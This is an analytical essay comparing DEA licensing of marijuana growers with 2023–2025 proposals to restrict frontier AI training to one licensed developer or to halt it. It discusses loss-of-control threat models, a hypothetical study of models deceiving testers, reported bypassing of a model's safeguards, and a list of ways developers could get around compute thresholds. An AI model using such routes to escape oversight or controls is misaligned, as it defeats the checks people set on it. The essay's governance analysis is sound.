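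MMJ then joined the lawsuit against the April 2026 order on state-licensed medical marijuana. It argued that the order let competitors into the market after MMJ had spent more than $10 million following the federal rules. The complaint has some merit, since DEA registered hundreds of dispensaries within about six months of the order, though under the easier Schedule III test.

### A refusal and a church

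In October 2025 DEA refused an application that MCRGC, a company in Manchester, Maine, had filed on October 3, 2016, two days after Scottsdale applied. The refusal gave MCRGC a final decision that it could ask an appeals court to review, which MMJ did not have. But the law allows only 30 days to file such a challenge, and after nine years without the business it planned, a company may not have the money for one.

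The D.C. Circuit has since questioned DEA about delay in a case brought by the Iowaska Church of Healing. The Iowa congregation wants a religious exemption to use ayahuasca, a drink containing the Schedule I drug DMT. The church's request differs from a grower's application, and judges' questions do not oblige DEA to act. The case could still help growers. In 2019 the court would not supervise DEA because Scottsdale had not shown a history of chronic delay, and each further case of this kind makes such a history easier to show.

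### How long each remedy took

The applicants' waiting times varied widely, even among those that applied within months of each other:

| Applicant | Applied | DEA's first public notice | Outcome | Time waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottsdale Research Institute | October 2016 | August 2019 | Registered, September 2021 | 5 years |
| MCRGC | October 2016 | August 2019 | Refused, October 2025 | 9 years |
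| University of Massachusetts (Craker) | February 2017 | August 2019 | Still pending in August 2022 | More than 5 years |
| Biopharmaceutical Research Company | March 2017 | August 2019 | Draft agreement by May 2021, then registered | At least 4 years |
| MMJ BioPharma Cultivation | December 2018 | August 2019 | No final decision by June 2026 | More than 7 years |
| Groff NA Hemplex | After May 2019 | 2020 | Registered by October 2021 | Less than 2½ years |

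Scottsdale's application date is the one DEA's lawyers gave the court. DEA's own notice gives November 29, 2016.

DEA published a notice 82 days after Scottsdale's 2019 petition, after nearly three years without one. The notice came a day before DEA's answer to the petition was due, so the suit very probably explains the timing. The suit is less likely to explain the new rule, since DEA had a draft ready within three months of the petition and must have started work on it before the petition. Scottsdale received its registration 27 months after the petition.

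Scottsdale paid for a suit that benefited everyone on the list, including its competitors. Biopharmaceutical Research Company got its notice on the same day as Scottsdale did, and its draft agreement at about the same time. Each applicant therefore has a reason to wait for another to sue.

The records suit was the quickest and produced the legal opinion within a month, but it did not move any application forward. The challenge to the 2020 rule failed after almost 19 months, by which time Scottsdale already had its registration.

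Only Craker's first lawsuit led directly to a decision on the merits, and he lost. According to his lawyers, DEA claimed to have lost his 2001 application and then did nothing for three years. He sued over the delay, and the court told DEA to respond. DEA instead served its order to show cause, and refused his application more than four years later. An applicant who forces a slow agency to act may only get a refusal sooner, though the applicant can then take that refusal to an appeals court.

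Scottsdale, Biopharmaceutical Research Company and Groff got their registrations once the government had finished its treaty review and written a rule under which it was willing to approve growers. The courts could speed up individual steps at DEA, but they did not make the government willing to approve growers. Congress could do more by extending to growers the rule it adopted in 2025 that lets some researchers start work if DEA does not act in time.

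## Proposals to reserve frontier AI training to one licensed developer

Five proposals from 2023 to 2025 would ban at least some frontier AI training, but they differ on who could continue. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would allow a single international developer. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) would keep that developer and also allow regulated companies to work at a smaller scale. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, would also send frontier development through one body. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025), a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, would license developers up to a cap without limiting their number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),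 would allow nobody to continue.

All five proposals are motivated by the fear that people could lose control of AI more capable than themselves, which could cause human extinction. The table gives compute thresholds in arithmetic operations. For scale, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Who could train at the frontier | Who could grant exceptions |
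|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations | One international developer | Nobody, once the treaty names the developer |
| Miotti | Training above 10²⁴ operations | One international developer | Certified regulators, only below 10²⁴ |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, for 20 years | One international developer | National regulators, through licenses |
| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ operations, or running a system above 10²⁰ a second | Several licensees, up to the cap | National authorities below the cap; an international agency could raise it |
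| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and much AI research | Nobody | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

### One international developer

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a treaty to create the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition but usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Only MAGIC could train models above the threshold. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to block anyone else's larger training runs, and would later also control the supply of AI chips.

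MAGIC's researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Staff would work on computers cut off from the internet and could go to prison for disclosing classified information. Non-compete clauses would keep them from doing similar work after they left.

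Most AI work would stay open to everyone. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical images or detect fraud. Outside safety researchers could study how models work internally, look for mathematical proofs of their limits, and work on giving them human values. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would also lend outsiders computing power and monitor how they used it.

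Hausenloy and colleagues do not describe how an outside laboratory could apply to become a second developer. They consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but warn that this could further weaken security and control. They also leave open which laws would enforce the ban.

Miotti, who wrote the first version of *Taking control* with Akash Wasil, would add a regulated band below the 10²⁴ threshold. To train a model in that band, a company would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. It might show that it understood how its model reached conclusions, or that bypassing the model's safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Anyone could train freely below the band, though Miotti gives no figure for where the band would begin.

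Miotti concedes that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system is safe in this sense. Until they do, a strict regulator would have to refuse every applicant, which would extend the ban to the whole band.

MAGIC would also set the threshold and lower it as training methods improved. An institution with that power could shut out other developers for its own convenience, and Miotti does not describe an appeals body that could hear their complaints. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offers draft language for the moratorium, based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

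Under ControlAI's three-phase plan, countries would first stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, for 20 years. They would then set up international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and finally develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control. A reader on the forum LessWrong described the idea as a joint project with "a ban on competitors".

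Other readers of *A Narrow Path* objected to its rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. ControlAI replied that the rule applied only to "found systems", which computers produce through mathematical optimization, and not to human-written software. One reader asked whether that definition covered nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. It seems to, so exempting human-written software does little for anyone working on modern AI models.

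Miotti co-wrote the first two of these plans and works at ControlAI, so the three are not independent endorsements of an exclusive developer. ControlAI has also proposed something less drastic in a brief for policymakers, which calls for national regulators to license frontier developers and would allow several.

### Licenses below a cap

Aguirre's cap on training computation is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's threshold, and was more than anyone had used for a model when he wrote. He would also cap how fast a system can run, because the most capable systems need a lot of computation both to train and to produce answers. Both caps would stay in place until an international agency judged it safe to raise them.

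Under the caps, Aguirre's *Appendixes* base a developer's obligations on whether its system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer needs no permission to train a system that is strong in only one, such as GPT-4, which Aguirre rates as general but neither autonomous nor expert. If a system is strong in two, the developer must register the training with a national authority. If it is strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training begins. Release requires stronger evidence of safety at each level.

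Aguirre also relies on lawsuits, because regulation takes years to write. Anyone who built a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could avoid this stricter liability by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

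Aguirre would enforce the caps by requiring large clusters of chips to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. He would also count toward a model's total the computation behind any larger model that supplied its training data, so a developer could not get around the cap by training a small model to copy a big one.

Aguirre endorses *A Narrow Path* too, but thinks it would need more political will than his own plan. Other proposals also combine supervised companies with international institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests official approval before training and again before release, and a development partnership between companies and governments allied with the United States. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a threshold above which developers would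 need rigorous oversight.

### A halt for everyone

MIRI's draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, which would together run a coalition open to other countries. It sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who plans a run of more than 10²² operations must submit the code and data, and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site.

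People could keep using existing models. Coalition members would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers do more with less computation. They cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The coalition would prohibit or monitor work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Members could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scientists could still use AI for particular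 tasks such as drug discovery and climate modeling.

The coalition's technical body could exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director judged safe, sometimes above the 10²⁴ limit. The exemptions apply to kinds of work, and none covers building more capable general AI.

Scher and colleagues reject a licensed developer because nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to give advanced AI human values. Supporters of MAGIC also face a dilemma over where to set the threshold. If it is low enough that crossing it is safe, governments and companies will want to cross it for their own projects. If crossing it is dangerous, MAGIC faces that danger too, since guards and isolated computers may not contain a system more capable than the people who built it.

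Hausenloy and colleagues can answer that MAGIC would stop if it could not prove its models safe. That would make its first years much like a halt, but its researchers would have a professional interest in judging the proof good enough. Under MIRI's plan, governments would decide when to resume, after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years. One suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is a "globally-monitored AI development project", so Scher and colleagues may eventually accept something like MAGIC.

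### The case against an exclusive developer

If frontier AI brings the economic and military advantages that proponents of MAGIC expect, whoever controlled MAGIC would have them without a rival. Outsiders could not legally repeat its experiments, and its staff could go to prison for describing secret ones. Governments would share control, but the most powerful members could dominate the institution and refuse to give up their power over it.

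Scher and colleagues respond to a similar objection to their own plan, conceding that governments could abuse powers to track chips and researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people will control it. This is a good defense of a halt, in which nobody gets the technology, but a weaker defense of MAGIC, whose purpose is eventually to build it. MAGIC's supporters would have to show that an international institution would use that power better than a few competing companies, and the plans contain little about courts, elections or other outside checks.

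*A Narrow Path* depends on national regulators with some independence from politicians. Such independence would be hard to achieve anywhere, and especially in China, whose participation any global ban would need.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralizing safety research could make it less efficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. Outside researchers would have to work on models below the threshold, which may not show the problems that matter most in more capable ones. MAGIC would also vet its findings before sharing them, because a technique that makes small models safer might make large ones more powerful. Some of its best safety work could therefore stay secret. Whether to accept this loss depends on how soon dangerous systems would otherwise arrive. Slower safety research is acceptable if the ban slows dangerous development much more.

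The threshold is another weakness, because computation predicts a model's abilities less well as methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time to compensate. A lower threshold catches more companies and universities, so a ban that at first affected a handful of developers could eventually cover much of the industry. Chips would also become cheaper and faster, making the ban harder to enforce. Restricting research, as MIRI proposes, would slow these advances but require policing what scientists publish and teach.

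*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or their uses. The law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on research or computing. Ball co-wrote the paper before joining the White House science office.

Regulating companies has advantages over licensing each training run. A regulator could examine a company's security, its internal use of unreleased models and its treatment of staff who raise concerns, none of which depends on the size of a single run. Developers could also try new methods without waiting for approval, and several could compete. But a company can follow every rule about its conduct and still build a system that nobody can control. Aguirre and Miotti would want someone to have the power to block training before it starts. A spending test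 could also miss a small company that had found a much cheaper method.

Drug approval is a common model for licensing AI, and Aguirre cites the FDA as an agency that has been vital to its industry despite its faults. The comparison is doubtful because a drug company brings the FDA a fixed product for a stated use, and years of experience have established what a good trial looks like. A frontier model has many uses, and people can change its behavior after approval. Users may also discover abilities that its developer missed.

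A bigger difference is that the FDA decides whether to approve a drug for sale after trials in patients, while officials under the proposals would have to decide before the model existed. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do. Regulators could examine a company's security and its plans for stopping a run, but they would be guessing about the main risk.

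Opponents argue against requiring licenses that nobody knows how to award, while the proposals' supporters argue that nobody should build a system whose risks they cannot assess. Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Refusing licenses for lack of evidence is easy to defend if the chance is near the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues use in their argument, but if the chance is tiny, refusals would give up useful technology for very little safety.

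### US licensing law in December 2026

No federal statute appears to require a company to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Unlike growing marijuana, training a model is lawful unless a rule forbids it. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires disclosure and incident reporting, but not a license.

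The federal government came closer to licensing in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary testing program for frontier models. *What Should Be Done*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that the program was really an involuntary approval system. Events that month gave the argument some support.

On June 9 Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the U.S. government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all its customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

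Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

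The directive rested on export control law, which already uses licenses. Under the "deemed export" rule, sharing a controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it, even inside the United States, and can require a license from the Commerce Department. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and the State Department, called the use of export controls on these models "unprecedented".

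By June 27 the government had lifted part of the ban and was choosing which companies could use Anthropic's models (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users of its new model. The Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on June 30 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

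The episode lasted 18 days and left no license requirement for these two models. It showed that the government can quickly take a released model off the market, and that a company may accept limits on a release without a formal order. Ball's strongest complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. However, the directive restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic or anyone else from training a more capable one.

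## What carries over to frontier AI training

The drug record weakens the case for an exclusive AI developer in one important respect, since some qualified researchers go without what they need when a single producer answers to a single gatekeeper. The record is much less useful for judging whether one developer is safer than several, because copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gives a thief the whole model, whereas stealing marijuana yields only the amount taken.

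Published work on licensing AI has mostly borrowed from agencies other than DEA. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) draws on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, the FDA's drug trials and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor permits. It also draws on the Atomic Energy Act for a way to classify research. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration for frontier models, which is closer to DEA's system in name. Nobody seems to have published a sustained comparison with DEA's registration of drug makers, so the judgments in the last column of this table are inferences from the drug record.

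| Element | Drug system | One licensed AI developer | Effect on the case for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Listed drugs and their close analogues | Training runs above a compute threshold | Does not bear on it |
| Number of licensees | One marijuana grower for about fifty years | One, named by treaty | Weakens it |
| Limits on output | Yearly quotas, national and per maker | A ceiling on each run | Weakens it |
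| Leakage | Little from research growers | Theft of weights | Does not bear on it |
| State custody | DEA buys the crop and often returns it at once | The developer is a public body that holds the weights | Weakens it, since one custodian can serve many makers |
| Outside access | A federal agency chose who received the crop | The developer or its member governments would choose | Weakens it |
| Evidence for lifting the ban | Came largely from state programs that broke federal law | Would come from the developer | Supports it against a total halt, weakens it against several developers |

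### Designing around the ban

The DEA can prove what a drug is by having a laboratory identify the molecule in a sample and compare it with the list. A compute threshold applies to the number of operations used to train a model, which the finished weights do not directly show, so an inspector needs records of the training run or access to the chips that performed it.

Chemists can alter a listed molecule slightly, which is why Congress added the rule on analogues. AI developers have more ways around a threshold:

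- They can split a run among several cloud companies so that each piece stays below the reporting level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to breaking up bank deposits to evade money-laundering rules.
- They can train over ordinary internet connections. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights this way, though the method may not keep up with the frontier.
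- They can find better training methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.
- They can train a smaller model and let it compute for longer on each answer.

Rules for new technology often fail this way. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then built a missile that left orbit before completing a full circle. In 1992 Congress wrote a law on home taping with digital tape recorders in mind. Its definitions left out music stored on computer hard drives, so a federal court later held that an early MP3 player fell outside the law.

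An AI version of the analogue rule would cover any model as capable as one trained above the threshold, whatever the size of its training run. Prosecutors could use it to punish a developer afterwards, but it would do little to prevent the harm, because people learn what a model can do only after it is trained and the weights exist. The drug system has the same weakness, but a new drug that turns out to be dangerous harms its users one dose at a time.

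Lawmakers could try to protect the threshold by restricting research into better methods, as MIRI proposes. Unlike marijuana growers, AI researchers might have a free-speech claim, because the restrictions would apply to their ideas. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about export licenses for encryption software, a federal trial court treated an academic's source code as speech, though the ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms but probably not weights. A ban on large training runs would therefore be easier to defend in court than the research restrictions that would keep it effective.

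### One licensee or several

The marijuana record gives little support to DEA's argument that each additional maker increases the risk of diversion, but the argument is stronger for AI. Suppose any licensed site has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything it holds to thieves. One grower with 2,000 kilograms has an expected loss of 40 kilograms a year, and five growers with 400 kilograms each have the same expected loss together. But if five AI developers have equally capable models, a single theft gives thieves a complete model. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 2 percent with one developer and about 9.6 percent with five, if the risks are independent.

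That calculation assumes every site is equally well guarded and equally tempting. A sole developer would hold the world's most valuable model and so attract more determined thieves, but a government could also concentrate its best security there. Nobody has measured either effect, and the history of the Mississippi garden cannot show which is larger.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that some market power in AI may be good, because the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies. Their argument supports tolerating a handful of developers but does not extend easily to a single developer. Licensing may leave only a handful even without a formal cap. AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that large companies can absorb the cost of pre-release approval much more easily than startups can. A regulator worried about too many licensees could start with strict security requirements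 and see how many applicants remained.

### Quotas and compute limits

The DEA caps the total amount of a drug that manufacturers may produce in a year, while the AI proposals limit the size of each training run. A limit on each run makes sense because a model's abilities depend more on its own training than on the country's total computation.

Regulators could still borrow the idea of a shared total. Suppose they allowed 10²⁶ operations a year for all frontier training. A single developer could use it all on one model, while four developers with equal shares could each use 2.5 × 10²⁵. The four would produce less capable models, assuming they did not pool their work. People who fear a sudden jump in capability may prefer that result. This argument for licensing several developers is missing from the proposals for a single developer.

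Compute may also be easier to meter than a crop. *How to not build AGI* describes chips that could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used in a training run. DEA has no equivalent for a field of plants, so it has to weigh the harvest. But someone may learn to cheat this metering. If governments stopped trusting it, Barnett writes, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, which would also end the lawful use of existing models.

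Compute is also a less stable measure than weight. A kilogram was the same amount of marijuana in 1974 and 2019, but the same number of training operations yields more capability each year. An AI quota would have to fall over time to keep the permitted level of capability constant.

### Stolen weights and state custody

Research growers have a good record on diversion, partly because they have held small amounts and thieves could buy the same drug more easily elsewhere. Neither would be true of the only frontier model in existence.

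The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. A connection of one gigabit per second could send that much in a little over two hours. Copying would leave the original in place, so an inventory like the one DEA requires every two years would show nothing missing. Ordinary training also spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions, called checkpoints, so a developer could keep a secret copy more easily than an outside thief could steal one.

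Barnett, who also worked on MIRI's draft agreement, calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. He bases his argument on how easily people can copy files and does not describe an actual theft of a frontier model, so his paper gives better evidence of how bad a theft would be than of how likely one is.

Some of the DEA's methods would still be useful, such as limiting access to as few employees as possible and recording every transfer. An AI regulator would also have to limit how much data can leave the building. And it would have to stop thefts before they happen, because police can seize a stolen crop but cannot be sure they have found every copy of a stolen file.

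The latest form of state custody of marijuana, in which the crop can stay with the grower throughout, is a poor precedent for AI. A government that bought a model's weights but left them on the developer's computers would control even less, because the developer would keep a working copy regardless of the contract. The Justice Department's 2018 opinion required direct physical access to the marijuana crop. For weights, the equivalent would be computers that the government runs and developers can use only on site.

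The plan for MAGIC, the proposed international consortium, comes close to this, since its staff would work on computers cut off from the internet. But the Single Convention separates the custodian from the growers and does not limit the number of growers. Governments could do the same for AI by building one secure site where several laboratories could train. Theft would remain a risk only at that site, and no single developer would control the research.

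### Access to the sole producer's model

Chemic Labs waited more than two years for 10 grams of marijuana from NIDA and did not get it. NIDA could at least say in general that its crop was limited. An AI developer could not say that about its weights, because giving another researcher access does not use them up. A gatekeeper could still refuse because computing time costs money or because a new user might leak the weights, but any other refusal would reflect its opinion of the researcher or the project.

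Governments have already started choosing who may use a frontier model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the US government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) makes much the same complaint as Dean Ball, that nobody knew what would make the models safe enough. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which opposes most regulation, but the government had indeed published no standard. Researchers whom NIDA turned down could at least dispute a written protocol review.

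Access to a finished model would not be enough for many safety researchers. Someone studying how a model comes to deceive people may need its training checkpoints, or may need to train several versions that differ in one respect. An exclusive developer could satisfy most requests and still fail to give these researchers what they need, just as NIDA gave Sue Sisley marijuana but not the kind that patients used.

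Drug law lets a scientist work under a colleague's registration. An AI law could similarly let outside researchers run experiments at the licensed site, under its security rules, without a license of their own. The developer should not decide who gets in, because it has a reason to turn away people who want to find its mistakes. An independent body could judge the security risk without that conflict of interest.

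### Evidence for lifting the ban

Schedule I restrictions made it hard to gather the evidence needed to reschedule marijuana, until state programs broke federal law and gave the federal health department patients to study. AI has no equivalent that supporters of a ban could welcome. A country outside the agreement might train a frontier model and show that it was harmless, but if the supporters' fears are right, that training could cause the catastrophe they want to prevent. They would have to get their evidence from work licensed under the ban.

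This favors an exclusive developer over a total halt, because the developer could study models above the threshold. MIRI answers that nobody should create the problems of more capable systems before learning how to solve them.

An exclusive developer would also be the main judge of its own evidence, just as NIDA was the main judge of its own supply. Several licensees could check one another, and outside researchers working on site could check them too.

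### Closets and data centers

The largest AI data centers are much harder to hide than marijuana plants, which anyone with a lamp and some seeds can grow in a closet. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a chart from a research group that tracks AI computing, lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest on November 6. Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. An undated Epoch AI page gives a higher figure, 1,246 megawatts, for Colossus 2 in Memphis and covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI finds the sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment.

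A company could not hide a frontier training site, so an agency enforcing a ban would know whom to watch, an advantage drug police never had. The small number of chip factories also helps, because governments can count new chips as they leave the factory.

How much the advantage is worth depends on the threshold. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 uses about 0.85 kilowatts for each chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100. A run can then be as large or small as this:

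| Size of run | Chips and time | Approximate power | Approximate cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (MAGIC, MIRI) | 1,600 for one week | 1.4 megawatts | $50 million |
| 10²⁷ operations (Aguirre) | 160,000 for ten weeks | 135 megawatts | $5 billion |

Epoch AI says data centers that use less than 100 megawatts are harder to find. Satellites might therefore catch someone who broke Aguirre's cap, but a run just above 10²⁴ operations would fit in a building that nobody would notice. To enforce the lower threshold, governments would have to track the chips themselves, which is why MIRI proposes moving any group of more than 16 chips into monitored buildings.

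Even that run is beyond almost anyone working at home, because few people can spend $50 million on specialized chips. That may change. If better methods let people train powerful AI on consumer hardware, controls would become onerous and fail sooner, according to the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* raises the possibility that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade.

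Theft of the weights would close the gap immediately. Barnett writes that a model that needed 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Regulators could control the data center and still face something like the marijuana problem once the weights leaked.

### Who wants to break the ban

Lawrence and Pozen's argument that drug bans backfire applies poorly to a ban on training, because it depends on many buyers who will pay more rather than stop buying. Tens of millions of buyers kept illegal marijuana growers in business, but very few people want to train a frontier model. Ordinary users want what AI can do for them, and all the proposals would leave existing models available.

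The few developers who want to train frontier models have a lot of money at stake. Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that developers must recover a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Companies in that position are more likely to lobby against a ban than to train in secret. Barnett expects them to lobby, and also worries about smuggled chips, which would be the closest parallel to the illegal drug trade.

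The more useful parallel is with the states, which licensed their own marijuana growers when the federal government lacked the police to stop them. Other countries could likewise license their own AI developers, and one country has even less power over another than the federal government has over California. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A ban that only some countries accepted could therefore fail as the marijuana ban did, even if everyone bound by it complied.

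### The cost of a wrong approval

If DEA had registered Craker by mistake, the worst likely result would have been the loss of less than 12 kilograms of marijuana, and DEA could then have revoked the registration. The harm from refusing him was also limited, though some medical research started later or never started.

An AI license granted by mistake could do permanent harm, because revoking it would not recover a dangerous model's weights once thieves or employees had spread them. Supporters of an exclusive developer therefore have good reason to put the burden of proof on applicants, even though DEA's use of that burden against Craker looks excessive for marijuana.

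Refusing a license can also make everyone less safe. That would happen if a second laboratory's research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points and its own training would add only 0.1, though refusal would be right if the numbers were reversed. Nobody can yet estimate either figure with any confidence. The argument for refusing is that a regulator can approve a laboratory next year that it turned down this year, while an approval may be harder to undo.

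It would be dangerous to copy the 2025 rule that lets some vetted drug researchers start work if the DEA does not act in time. An understaffed office could then approve an irreversible frontier training run by missing a deadline. An AI law could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal that the applicant can challenge directly in court.

### Fast technology, slow permission

Scottsdale waited five years for its registration. According to Epoch AI's data on the largest sites, the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Even the fastest application from a new marijuana grower under the present deadlines, at roughly 186 days, would take up most of one doubling period. Mark and Scher consider the mismatch in pace between administrative procedure and AI progress the largest obstacle to approval rules.

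US officials have worked on a much shorter timescale with AI. President Trump's June 2026 order provides for voluntary government vetting of up to a month before a model's release, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing. The restrictions on Anthropic's models later that month lasted 18 days.

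That speed came with fewer procedural protections. Craker received written charges, nine days of hearings and a long decision that he could challenge in court, while Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño, who dislikes FDA-style approval, still thinks a formal process would be better than this one because it would offer reasons and an appeal. In drug registration, though, these protections have not by themselves produced timely decisions. An AI law would need both published reasons and a deadline that a court could enforce.

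### A second laboratory applies

Suppose Congress bans training above 10²⁴ operations, licenses one developer, and applies the six public-interest factors from drug law to anyone else who seeks a license. A university laboratory wants to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, saving checkpoints throughout, to find out when the model starts to deceive the people testing it. The training run would need 1,600 chips for ten weeks. The licensed developer has refused to share its own checkpoints.

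The first factor covers control of diversion and the number of manufacturers, and the result depends on how the agency reads it. Under the reading DEA defended in *Noramco*, only diversion matters. The laboratory would then have to show that it could protect its weights, perhaps by training on guarded, isolated computers with strict limits on outgoing data. The agency could respond that a second set of weights always makes theft harder to control. That argument, which was weak for marijuana, would be reasonable here, so the laboratory would need strong evidence of its security.

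Under the reading Leonhart applied against Craker, the laboratory would have to prove that either the existing supply or competition is inadequate. The developer lets approved outsiders query its model for free, and its capacity exceeds anything the laboratory plans, as the Mississippi stock exceeded Craker's proposed crop. The agency could argue that the developer's refusal to share checkpoints reflects a judgment about the project rather than a shortage. The laboratory would probably lose on this factor. Judge Bittner's version of the same reading would favor the laboratory, because she asked whether every researcher with a legitimate need could get the product.

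The other five factors do not depend on the choice of reading:

- State and local law would probably cause no difficulty. The laboratory would have to meet disclosure rules such as California's, if they applied to it.
- Technical progress would count in its favor, which is a mistake in the copied law. Better ways of making a drug are harmless to the drug system, but better training methods weaken the threshold. Congress would have to reward progress in safety and leave out progress in efficiency.
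- Nobody at the laboratory has a relevant conviction.
- Past experience would count against it. Only the licensed developer can lawfully train above the threshold, so every newcomer lacks experience, as Craker did.
- Public health and safety would become the main test. The laboratory would have to show, before training its model, that it would not be dangerous.

Under the diversion reading, the laboratory has a reasonable chance if it can satisfy the agency on security and on the last factor. Under Leonhart's reading, it starts at a serious disadvantage. It could still win approval, because the agency weighs the factors together, but an agency inclined to refuse would have an easy reason.

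The registration procedure would be another obstacle for new applicants, because drug law gives existing manufacturers a chance to object to them. With only one licensed AI developer, that developer would be commenting on whether it should keep its own monopoly.

The next table applies real waiting times from the marijuana cases to the laboratory's application. It assumes that better methods continue to cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, the lowest of Barnett's estimates.

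| Precedent | Time to a decision | Result | Operations then needed for an equally capable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present deadlines, with no hearing | 186 days | Approval possible | 5.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Scottsdale | 5 years | Registered | 4 × 10²² |
| Craker's first application | 7½ years | Refused | 3 × 10²¹ |
| MCRGC, the company in Maine | 9 years | Refused | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The later rows are rough estimates, since the rate might not last and a ban on research would slow it. The laboratory could sue over the delay, but the lawsuits in the marijuana cases mostly got applicants only the next procedural step. While it waited, the laboratory would have to keep its researchers together and either pay for about $50 million worth of chips or give up its place in a supplier's queue.

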